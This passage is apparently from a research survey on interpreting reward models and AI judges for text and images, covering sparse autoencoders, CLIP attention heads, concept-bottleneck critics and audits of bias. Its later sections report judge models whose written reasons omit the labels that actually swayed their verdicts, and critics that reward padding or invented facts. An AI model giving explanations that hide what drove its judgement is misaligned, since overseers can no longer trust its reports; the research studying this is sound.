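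Passing both tests doesn't prove a reason correct either, because any movement in the right direction counts, however small, and a rewrite can change more than intended. In another example, someone asks why waves are always on land. The reason under test was that the better answer invited the user to say what type of wave they meant. To add this to the worse answer, the rewriting model replaced the sentence "Are there water waves on the moon?" with a question about the type of wave. The score rose by 2.5, but removing the irrelevant question about the moon may have been enough to raise it.

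Rewriting can also add the rewriting model's own style to a text. If the model makes any text slightly more polished, and the critic rewards that polish with 0.3 points, adding an emoji would appear to be worth 0.3 points more than it is. RATE, an earlier method that He and colleagues mention, corrects for this by rewriting twice. The program adds the emoji, removes it from the new version, and compares the two rewritten texts. Both have been polished, so most of the effect of the polish cancels out. The method can't remove errors that happen only when adding the emoji or only when removing it.

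He and colleagues also looked for reasons that passed both tests in cases where a critic had disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral-7B, they grouped these reasons into six habits, including rewarding padding, formal language and precise statements of uncertainty. They then added the habits to answers people had rejected and trained the critic to keep scoring those answers lower. Its accuracy on a test of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on identifying the habits.

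### Describing the choices in words

Another approach is to study the human choices a critic learned from. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) derives a short list of written principles from a set of preferences, then uses language models as annotators to evaluate the principles. This reverses constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write the principles first and a language model applies them. Findeis and colleagues hope that such lists will help developers notice undesirable biases in the annotations.

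Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, begin with numbers and add the words later. They embed the two answers in each comparison, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks on other pairs whether the description predicts when the feature is active. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature is related to the annotators' choices:

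P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the two answers, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry rule. A positive β means that annotators tended to choose answers with more of the feature, compared with other answers of similar length.

The researchers applied this method to seven datasets and found that annotators in different datasets often had opposite preferences. Reddit users liked jokes and slang, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them. On LMArena, a public voting site for chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of these pairs, people chose an answer containing unsafe material over the refusal. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and so train the critic on contradictory preferences.

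In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Most requests had nothing to do with the environment, and annotators apparently disliked the digression. Hostility to the subject seems an unlikely explanation, because about three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. A critic trained on these choices could still learn to give sustainability a low score even when someone asks about it.

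The features are good at finding patterns like this, but they don't fully explain the choices. On average, they captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down their reasons, and 60% of those reasons matched at least one active feature. Four random inactive features matched 33% of the time, so some matches may be due to chance. Movva and colleagues also say they can't be sure the features caused anyone's choice.

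A critic's preferences can also differ from those in its training data. The critics that favoured "Love" and those that favoured "Freedom" had learned from the same preferences, so describing those preferences could not have explained why the critics differed.

In an experiment with the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 choices in which people had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, then trained a critic on the corrected data. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities didn't measurably suffer. In this case, the description of the annotators' choices had identified something the critic learned. Running the regression on the critic's choices instead of the annotators' would describe the critic more directly. It would show which features go with a high score, though it still wouldn't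 prove what caused the score.

### Attributes that nobody named

Counterfactual pairs and the list of 15 attributes can only test what someone thought to name. They can show something surprising about a named attribute, such as a higher score for disrespect, but they would never have found "sonder".

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to suggest possible biases and refine the suggestions over several rounds. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing, a bias few people would have listed in advance. It also often favoured answers with invented facts. RewardExplainer can similarly find biases that nobody listed beforehand. Both methods depend on a language model to identify and describe biases, so they could miss those that language models tend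 to overlook.

Exhaustive scoring doesn't depend on anyone's suggestions, but a person still has to spot the interesting entries among 128,000 tokens. Movva and colleagues' method finds features before anyone names them, so it is the most promising of these methods for finding attributes that nobody has thought of. But it can find only attributes that the embeddings record and that vary in the data. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

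The method was developed for text, but the same steps should work with embeddings of pictures. In the street example, it would probably find a single feature for sharp pictures of European streets, because sharpness and European streets always appeared together. A language model asked to describe that feature might well write "sharper image" and leave out Europe.

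## Looking inside the critic

A researcher who has a critic's weights can trace how it calculates a score from a picture, and can switch off parts of the calculation to see what changes. In the street example, this might show whether the critic rewards sharp pictures or European streets, even though the two always appeared together in the training pairs.

### Heat maps

The most familiar method of this kind produces a heat map, a copy of the picture in which the areas that most affected the score are brightest. A simple version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The larger the change, the brighter the program makes that pixel on the map. For a text, the program does the same with the numbers that represent each word. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, takes gradients at a late layer of the network, which gives a smoother map that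 highlights larger areas.

A heat map shows which part of a picture affected the critic's score, but it can't show which property of that part did. Suppose a portrait has only three pixels, two on the cheek with brightness 0.6 and 0.4, and one in the background. One critic rewards pale skin, so its score is the sum of the two cheek pixels. Another rewards smooth skin, so its score is minus the difference between them. The first critic's gradient is +1 for both cheek pixels. The second critic's gradient is −1 for the brighter pixel and +1 for the darker one, since bringing them closer together would raise the score. Both gradients are zero for the background pixel. A map that shows only the size of the gradient is therefore the same for both critics.

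Keeping the plus and minus signs would distinguish these two, but a real cheek has thousands of pixels, and most people would see only a bright face. They couldn't tell whether youth, paleness or smooth skin had produced the score.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) makes a similar point about size and shape, which affect a model's output but have no location. It also compares several kinds of heat map by how well the bright area matches the object's outline. Grad-CAM got 70.3% of pixels right, and the paper's own method got 75.2%. This only tests location, so a map could outline a nurse perfectly without showing why the nurse scored well.

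### Attention heads with labels

Gandelsman and colleagues' main method divides up the embedding instead of the picture. The versions of CLIP they studied cut a picture into square patches and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that collect information from the patches, and each head adds its result to a running total. Apart from some rescaling, the embedding is that total, so the match with a text is also a sum:

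t · p = t · c₁ + t · c₂ + … + the rest of the network

Here t is the text's embedding, p is the picture's, and c₁ and c₂ are what the first and second heads added. The same would work for the LAION aesthetic predictor, with its weights w in place of t.

The researchers tested which parts of CLIP matter by replacing a part's contribution with its average over many pictures and checking how well CLIP could still name the objects in photographs. In the large version of CLIP, nearly all the direct effect came from the 64 heads in the last four attention layers.

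They then labelled these heads with a program called TextSpan. It starts from 3,498 descriptions, most of them general ones written by ChatGPT, and picks the one that accounts for the most variation in a head's output across many pictures. It then removes that variation and repeats the search. The top descriptions for one head were nearly all places, such as the Arizona desert and Seoul. Other heads dealt mainly with colours, textures or the number of things in the picture. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions accounted for, CLIP's accuracy fell from 75.25% to 72.77%, so the descriptions covered most of what mattered for naming objects.

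Gandelsman and colleagues tested the effect of switching off the heads they had labelled as dealing with places. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures that show waterbirds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. Models often misidentify a waterbird on land. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

| Heads switched off | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
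|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads (best of five tries) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Place heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In all three models, switching off the place heads helped more than switching off random ones, which is good evidence that the labels were meaningful. But the gain was smallest for ViT-H/14, which *ReNO* (2024) identifies as the base model of both PickScore and HPS v2. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, since *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) found larger CLIP models generally easier to interpret. Training on people's choices may also have changed what the heads do, so anyone studying PickScore would need to label them again. The method would need more adapting for HPSv3, which starts from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026).

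The method counts only what each head adds directly and leaves out how early layers influence later ones. Some heads also had no clear role. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that a network has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to represent several. A head labelled "places" might therefore also respond to weather or architecture.

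### A picture as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe an embedding with a short list of words. Their vocabulary consists of 10,000 common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from LAION's captions. For each picture, a program looks for the amounts of each word that make

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

as small as possible. Here z is the picture's embedding, C holds the embeddings of all the words, and w is the list of amounts, none of which can be negative. The first term is the error in rebuilding the picture's embedding from the words. The second adds up the amounts and multiplies the total by a penalty, which pushes most of them to zero. Between 5 and 20 words usually remain. The researchers ruled out negative amounts because few concepts have a meaningful opposite, and nobody knows what a negative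 tiger looks like.

The word lists can reveal things that nobody was looking for. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". The researchers then checked the 600 pictures in that class and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

If a critic's score is a weighted sum of the embedding, the same list of words also divides up the score. Each word contributes its amount in the picture multiplied by the points the critic gives per unit of that word. The part of the embedding that the words don't rebuild also gets a score, which this report calls the remainder. Suppose an aesthetic predictor scores two portraits of nurses, one of a woman and one of a man, and both portraits contain the same amounts of three concepts.

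| Part of the score | Amount | Points per unit | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Soft light" | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| "Smile" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Hospital" | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Remainder | | | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Constant | | | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Score | | | 7.0 | 6.4 |

The remainder contributes more to the score of the woman's portrait than the soft light does, and it accounts for the whole gap of 0.6 between the portraits. Someone who saw only the named concepts would miss this and attribute the high score to the light. A large remainder means that the critic is responding to something not on the list, which could be the sitter's sex or just the sharpness of the photograph.

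In practice, SpLiCE leaves much of an embedding unexplained. The embeddings it rebuilt were often no closer to the originals than those rebuilt from random directions, although CLIP could still classify pictures well with them. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly "non-semantic" noise, which they say includes lighting and camera orientation. Losing that information may be harmless for recognising a dog, but lighting could account for much of an aesthetic predictor's score.

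The words in an explanation can also hide a critic's bias. CLIP already matches "nurse" more closely with pictures of women, so an explanation containing the word "nurse" may partly reflect the critic's higher scores for pictures of women, with no reference to gender.

To test the labels, the researchers removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the word lists for celebrity portraits. CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while its accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit mostly had the expected effect, though some information about glasses may have remained under other words.

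### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features instead of using a vocabulary that someone chose. Its encoder compares an embedding or hidden representation with thousands of learned directions and, in one common design, sets all but the strongest matches to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining direction by the strength of its match and adds the results to rebuild the original. Training adjusts the directions to make the rebuilt version as accurate as possible.

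Suppose the original is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The matches are 3, 4 and 5. If the autoencoder keeps only the strongest match, it rebuilds the original exactly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), using one feature in place of two numbers.

The features have no names, so a language model usually describes them, as in the study by Movva and colleagues. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) rates such descriptions by how well they predict when a feature is active. A description can rate highly even if the feature has no effect on any score.

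*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) rebuilt CLIP's embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals, while keeping 80% of the features at zero. That is much closer than SpLiCE gets, but even a tiny error can matter to a critic's score. If an embedding is (10, 0.5) and the rebuilt version is (10, 0), their cosine similarity is above 0.99. Yet a critic with weights (0.1, 4) scores the original 3 and the rebuilt version only 1, because two-thirds of the score came from the part that the autoencoder lost. *IR³* (2026), which applies a sparse autoencoder to rewards for language models, tries to prevent this by adding a training penalty for errors along the direction that determines the score.

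Changing a feature doesn't always have a clear effect. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10% to 15% of CLIP's neurons and features could steer its output. Still, suppressing selected features made CLIP harder to fool with written words, such as those that led it to classify a chihuahua as a pizza.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) test the labels more directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They made pairs of artificial pictures that differ in exactly one attribute, then checked whether the feature matched to that attribute changed in the expected direction while the others stayed the same. In autoencoders for CLIP and another image network, DINOv2, adding more features sometimes made the results worse, so a longer, seemingly more detailed list of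 features can be a less reliable guide to the picture.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a dual encoder to have sparse features from the start and reports competitive performance, so future critics could start with a more readable embedding. So far this research has mostly dealt with CLIP itself. No published study seems to have trained a sparse autoencoder on PickScore or another image preference model, and the more direct evidence about critics comes from work on text.

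### A reward model made of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a sparse autoencoder into a reward model called SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama language model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary text. They then discarded the layers above it and added a scoring layer, so the score became

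score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

where z is the strength of each feature and w is the weight that the critic gives it. Finally, they trained the scoring layer and the layers below the autoencoder on people's preferences, as for any reward model.

The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional critic built on a Llama model of similar original size. Using readable features evidently didn't reduce accuracy much. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, but the comparison has no conventional critics of their size, so it isn't clear whether they lost accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one, the largest version still scored 68.4, so the trained encoder helped, but much of the accuracy didn't depend on it.

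GPT-4o wrote the feature labels, and some are more favorable than the examples justify. A feature labelled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and it activates on advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A critic that rewards this feature may be partly rewarding polite endings. A complete breakdown of a score can also be long, because up to 192 of about 65,000 features can contribute to it in the largest version.

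The researchers tested whether a feature worked as labelled. They used a method from *SAFER* (2025) to pick a feature that was more active in the preferred answers to safety questions than in the rejected ones, then multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, and other scores hardly changed.

The label predicted this result, but part of it follows from the design. In a weighted sum, changing a feature's weight can only affect answers in which that feature is active. The experiment therefore shows that the feature was active mainly in safe answers. It doesn't show whether the feature responds to safety or to something that safe answers share, such as the wording of a refusal. A better test would be to make an answer safer without changing its style, then check both the feature and the score.

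*SparseRM* (2025) builds a critic from selected features of a language model. Of the critic's ten most prominent features for truthfulness, four had labels about correctness and another was labelled "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". That feature might help the critic spot false statements, but it could also lead it to penalise a harmless joke. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examined features that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad, and found that they mostly tracked whether the answer was complete.

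### What a probe can recover

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden representation. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, used probes to build MRMBench, a benchmark for reward models. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

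In the easier version, with two possible labels for each property, the probes averaged 79.6% on the best critic. They recovered harmlessness from this critic 90.9% of the time but coherence only 69.9%, and no critic did well on every property.

Some of the high figures probably mean little. Five critics have exactly the same result for complexity, 90.9%. If about 91% of the test answers have the same label, a probe could get this result by always giving that label, without learning anything from the critic.

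Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the critic uses the property. Suppose the first number in a representation records quality and the second records length, and the scoring weights are (1, 0). Answers at (2, 1) and (2, 5) both score 2. A probe can distinguish the short answer from the long one perfectly, but length has no effect on the score. A reward model starts as a language model, so its representation may contain a lot of information that the scoring layer doesn't use.

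Huo and colleagues also tried to identify what a critic relies on when it scores a particular answer. They grouped the representations of labelled answers into clusters, then measured how close a new answer was to the centre of each one. If it is close to a cluster, they take this as a sign that the critic relies on the property that cluster represents. For example, the question "How to make a pipe bomb?" was close to the harmlessness clusters. But this may show only what the question is about. The researchers didn't test whether changing the answer's harmfulness, or removing that information from the representation, would change the score.

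The distances also helped in training a language model. When the researchers skipped answers that were far from every cluster, the trained model won 62.5% of comparisons with the untrained version. It won 57.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of answers at random. The critic may be unable to score answers reliably when they are far from all the clusters, and a developer can skip those answers without knowing what the critic relies on.

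### When it is worth looking inside

An earlier audit shows that scores alone can leave questions about a critic unsettled. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, which generates faces. They used it to score every photograph in its training set. Human labellers classed 74% of the 100 highest-scoring faces as white and none as Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest-scoring. Brighter and redder pictures scored higher. In a second set of photographs, men with long hair scored lower than men with short hair, and Black men with long hair scored lowest of all.

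Many of the top-scoring pictures showed pink hair, although it was rare in the training set, so the scores didn't simply follow how common a feature was there. Grissom and colleagues call this pathological, but there may be a more ordinary explanation. An ideal discriminator's score depends on how common a picture is among the real photographs compared with the generator's output. If the generator drew pink hair even more rarely than it appeared in the photographs, pink hair would be a good sign that a picture was real.

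The researchers used regression to separate skin tone from brightness and colour, and concluded that brightness couldn't explain the whole difference. But they worked only with scores and existing photographs, so their evidence is mostly correlational. NVIDIA had published the model, so someone could use its weights to look for the features that respond to brightness, switch them off, and check whether the gap in scores between Black and white faces remained. This would also avoid a problem with counterfactual pairs, where the editing program can accidentally change the lighting along with the skin.

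A researcher can't look inside a critic that a company keeps private, but can still test it with counterfactual pairs, which need only the scores. Features also need labels, which people or language models have to write and can get wrong. Researchers usually find features by looking for an association with some behaviour, but according to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the feature with the strongest association need not have the largest effect when someone changes it. Researchers therefore need to test each important label separately by changing its feature.

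Looking inside a critic built on CLIP might show whether it rewards sharpness or Europe, even if its training pairs couldn't. CLIP learned from captioned pictures of all sorts, presumably including sharp ones of Lagos and blurred ones of Lyon, so its embedding probably represents sharpness and Europe at least partly separately. A researcher could switch off the attention heads that respond to place and see whether the Lyon picture still scored higher. If it didn't, the critic had probably been rewarding Europe. But those heads might also respond to weather, so the researcher should also compare pictures of Lagos and Lyon taken in the same weather.

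## Critics built to explain themselves

A developer can build a critic whose score comes from named parts, or one that writes down its reasons, instead of trying to analyze a finished critic. Someone who disagrees with a score can then dispute a specific part or reason. The names and reasons still need testing, because a part called "honesty" may respond mostly to length.

### Scores from named concepts

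In a concept bottleneck, a network first estimates a short list of properties that people understand, and a simple formula then computes the result from those estimates alone.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a critic of this kind for text. Its input is a request and an answer, which the language model Llama 2 turns into embeddings. One small network estimates ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Another reads only the request and sets a weight for each concept. The output is

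score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

where c is the estimate for each concept and w is its weight. Safety might count for a lot in a question about medicines and for almost nothing in one about spelling.

Training such a critic requires labels for each concept as well as overall preferences. For each pair of answers, someone has to decide which is more honest, which is more readable, and so on. The researchers used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 63,967 requests and four answers to each. Labelling just one pair per request on all ten concepts would take about 640,000 labels, so they had a program choose which labels to collect, 320 at a time.

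The rule that worked best was expected information gain. Imagine many versions of the critic that all fit the labels bought so far. For each possible purchase, the program calculates

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and zero at certainty. If every version gives a probability of 0.5 that answer A is more honest, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, because the two answers are close and the critic would learn nothing from a label. If half the versions give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each version's uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. The gain is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because the label will show which versions are wrong.

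Over five runs, the critic learned the concepts faster with this rule than by buying labels at random. Buying the labels the critic predicted with the least confidence made little difference. Accuracy at predicting the overall preference was about the same under every rule.

Laguna and colleagues conclude that their method makes the critic more interpretable without sacrificing accuracy. But their experiments compared ways of acquiring labels and didn't compare an interpretable critic with an ordinary one. GPT-4o labelled the concepts, and the researchers calculated each overall preference as a weighted combination of those labels instead of asking people to choose. The critic also adds up ten weighted concepts, so its form matches the way the preferences were made. Human annotators who cared about something missing from the list of concepts would be a harder test.

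A concept estimate can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as leakage. This critic learns its concepts and its overall preferences at the same time, so if longer answers tend to be preferred, training can make the honesty score partly reflect length.

### Nineteen scores for text

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had already built a critic of nearly the same form, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They kept an existing reward model's network fixed and fitted 19 named scores to ratings from eight datasets. Ratings hold more information than choices between two answers, which don't distinguish a pair rated 1 and 5 from a pair rated 2 and 3. A small network called a gate reads the request and gives the 19 scores non-negative weights that add up to 1. They trained the gate on preferences, using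 the Bradley-Terry rule.

The researchers wanted a developer who saw 60% of a score coming from length to be able to take length out. This turned out to be harder than deleting one score, because most of the other named scores also rose with verbosity. The preference for long answers would have survived under other names. They therefore corrected each score:

adjusted score = named score − λ × verbosity score

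They chose λ separately for each named score, so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose a long answer gets 4.0 for helpfulness and 3.0 for verbosity, while a short one gets 3.6 and 1.0. If λ is 0.5, the adjusted scores are 2.5 and 3.1, so the short answer now ranks higher.

The correction was possible only because verbosity was one of the 19 names. The correction works on average, so it may mark down a long answer to a question that needs one.

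The names don't describe how the network arrives at its scores, either. *reward-lens* (2026) traced the gap between better and worse answers through the layers of ArmoRM and of a critic that gives a single score. In ArmoRM the gap formed in earlier layers on average, and its depth varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's gate and multiple scores.

### Sixty-one questions about a picture

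*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) breaks the judgement of an image into 61 yes-or-no questions. Annotators answered them for 48,000 images, and a vision-language model learned to give the same answers. Each question has a weight, and the critic's score is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes.

The researchers fitted the weights to 44,000 choices between images. They had worded the questions so that "yes" should be the better answer, and they set any negative weight to zero. The table shows some of the published weights and how often the model's answers matched annotators' answers.

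| Question | Weight | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 2.354 | Not given |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.583 | 99.7% |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 | 77.0% |
| Is the main subject prominent? | 0.131 | 86.3% |
| Are the human hands perfect? | 0.072 | 90.2% |
| Is the human face very beautiful? | 0 | 65.5% |
| Are the human hands essentially correct? | 0 | 25.8% |

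Few image critics are this open, and the table is useful even where it is unflattering. The weight for matching the prompt is larger than the sum of all the others, which is about 2.24. For images, VQAScore, another learned critic, judges this match instead of the trained question-answering model, so the largest named part of the score is itself a number without a reason.

The results of Mannering and colleagues make a preference for attractive faces a concern, and the zero weight for beautiful faces doesn't rule one out. The rule against negative weights could have produced the zero. The annotators' scale for faces also ran from "serious errors" to "very beautiful", so it combined good looks with correct drawing. A preference for attractive faces could still affect the score through the prompt match, or through a question about whether the image evokes a very positive emotional response,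 which has a weight of 0.051. Scoring edited faces, as Mannering and colleagues did, would show whether it does.

### Named inputs beside an opaque one

Oprea and Bâra added four named inputs to ordinary text critics, which raised their best critic's accuracy on pairs of answers from 72% to 83%. Toxicity was the most useful input on its own, followed by similarity to the request.

The size of the improvement is a little puzzling, because preferred and rejected answers hardly differed on some of these inputs. Preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the refusal rate was about 72% to 73% in both groups. Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to combinations of inputs. Their search for bias mostly compares preferred answers with rejected ones, so it describes the annotators' choices more than the critic's scores.

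Oprea and Bâra also estimated how much individual words contributed to a score. In an answer advising a heavy drinker to try deep breaths or mindfulness when stressed, "alcohol" contributed 0.72 and "mindfulness" 0.29. In the rejected answer, which said it was glad the user was enjoying the alcohol, "alcohol" contributed only 0.14. They conclude that the critic rewards supportive framing rather than particular words. The difference fits that reading, but the method only measures the contributions of words, and the researchers supplied the idea of framing themselves.

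Because the text embedding still feeds into this critic's score, a hidden preference doesn't need to pass through any of the named inputs.

### Where a hidden preference can go

In a true bottleneck, a hidden preference can affect the result only through a named score. For example, a critic might use three named scores to rate two pictures for the prompt "a busy street".

| Named score | Weight | Lyon | Lagos |
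|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt match | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sharpness | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Appeal | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Overall | | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The Lyon picture's score of 0.70 consists of 0.40 for prompt match, 0.12 for sharpness and 0.18 for appeal. This breakdown is correct, and it usefully shows that the whole gap between the Lyon and Lagos pictures comes from appeal, but it doesn't show why the Lagos picture scores lower on appeal. If the annotators preferred European streets, that preference would most likely affect the appeal score. The appeal score is like the unexplained remainder when a program describes a picture as a sum of words, except that the label "appeal" sounds like an explanation.

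Suppose the developer replaces "appeal" with a more specific question, "Is the composition clear?", and has a judge model answer it. The judge describes the café tables in Lyon as lively and answers yes, but describes the market stalls in Lagos as cluttered and answers no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, Lyon now scores 0.82 and Lagos 0.52. The gap has grown from 0.06 to 0.30 because a yes-or-no answer can turn a slight leaning into a difference equal to the question's full weight. VisionReward reduces this effect by asking several increasingly strict questions about the same property, such as whether an image is clear and whether it is very clear.

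Deleting the "appeal" score may not work either. If the developer refits the other two scores to the same choices, the prompt match score can come to reflect the preference, much as most of ArmoRM's scores had come to reflect verbosity.

Named scores do make the preference easier to find. A tester can compare matched pictures on one score at a time, which would reveal two biases that cancel out in the total.

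### Rubrics and critiques

The judge in the street example was applying a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge grades the work on each criterion, and a fixed formula usually combines the grades. The yes-or-no questions that Ban and colleagues generated for each prompt are a rubric. Anyone can read a rubric, and a developer can change a line without retraining anything, but how the judge interprets "clear composition" still depends on its weights.

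A judge can also write a critique of the work before giving a numerical score. A language model produces each token from everything that comes before it, so the critique can influence the score only if it comes first. Even then, it needn't be the cause of the score. The model may already favour one answer after reading both, and the critique may follow that leaning.

### Changing what the reasons leave out

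One way to test written reasons is to change something they don't mention and see whether the verdict changes. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judge models this way. Each judge read two stories written for the same prompt, or two answers to the same factual question, then chose the better one and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, such as a date of 2025 or 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

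If a judge picks the first story 80% of the time when it is labeled 2025 and 50% of the time when it is labeled 1950, the shift is 30 percentage points. The table gives some of the results for stories, each based on 100 pairs.

| Judge | Labels | Shift, in points | Reasons that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old text | 71 | 0% |
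| Claude 3 Haiku | Educated or uneducated author | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human or AI author | 45 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | New or old text | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | New or old text | 9 | 1% |

Marioriyad and colleagues report an average shift of about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. The judges mentioned the labels in their reasons about 2% of the time for stories and 10% for factual answers. So their reasons were less informative for stories, which have no correct answer to check them against. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), got similar results with labels for date and source, and its judges never mentioned those labels in their reasons.

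Mentioning a label didn't prevent the bias. On factual questions, Gemma 3 referred to the dates in 46% of its reasons, but its verdicts still shifted by 37 points. A mention also didn't mean that the label had affected the verdict. Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity produced only small, inconsistent shifts, yet on factual questions Qwen3 mentioned the ethnicity label in 46% of its reasons while its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. An auditor who read the judges' reasons would have worried about ethnicity in Qwen3 and missed the effect of dates on Claude 3 Haiku.

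A brief reason has to leave most things out, so an omission isn't always a false statement. A date can also be fair evidence about a factual answer, though it is hard to see why a story should be better for being new. The labels were separate from the texts, so the study doesn't show how well judges report the influence of the writing itself. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work on language models' reasoning that also found models following hidden hints without acknowledging them.

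Neither study used pictures, but the test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could take one photograph of a street that might be almost anywhere, caption it "Lyon" for half the trials and "Lagos" for the other half, and compare the grades and reasons given under each caption.

### Writing down the evidence first

In the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, the required output put the verdict before the reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges do better when they record evidence first. They gave five small open models three kinds of instructions for comparing summaries of a document:

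- The direct judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation.
- The judge with named criteria also has to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- The evidence-first judge writes notes on those four criteria, with quotations, before any verdict. It can't edit the notes afterwards and has to base its scores on them.

In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same language model, so neither should have been preferred. The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone without changing the facts. In another test, they mislabeled the kind of system that wrote each summary, then revealed the true labels after the verdict. The table gives the range across the five models.

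| Instructions | Shift towards padded summary | Shift towards confident summary | Verdicts changed after the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 4–11 points | 76–85% |
| Named criteria | 9–14 points | 8–14 points | 76–82% |
| Evidence first | 0–2 points | 0–2 points | 5–22% |

Naming the criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding and a confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earned extra credit under criteria such as fluency. Padding could similarly pass for completeness. Something similar happened with "clear composition" in the street example, where an irrelevant difference was counted under a reasonable criterion.

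Writing the evidence first seems to have helped a great deal, but part of the improvement may come from ties. Without labels, the evidence-first judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while the direct judges called almost none equal. A judge that nearly always answers "tie" makes few choices that could shift. "Tie" was a good answer for these pairs, but the results provide little evidence of how well the method chooses between summaries that really differ.

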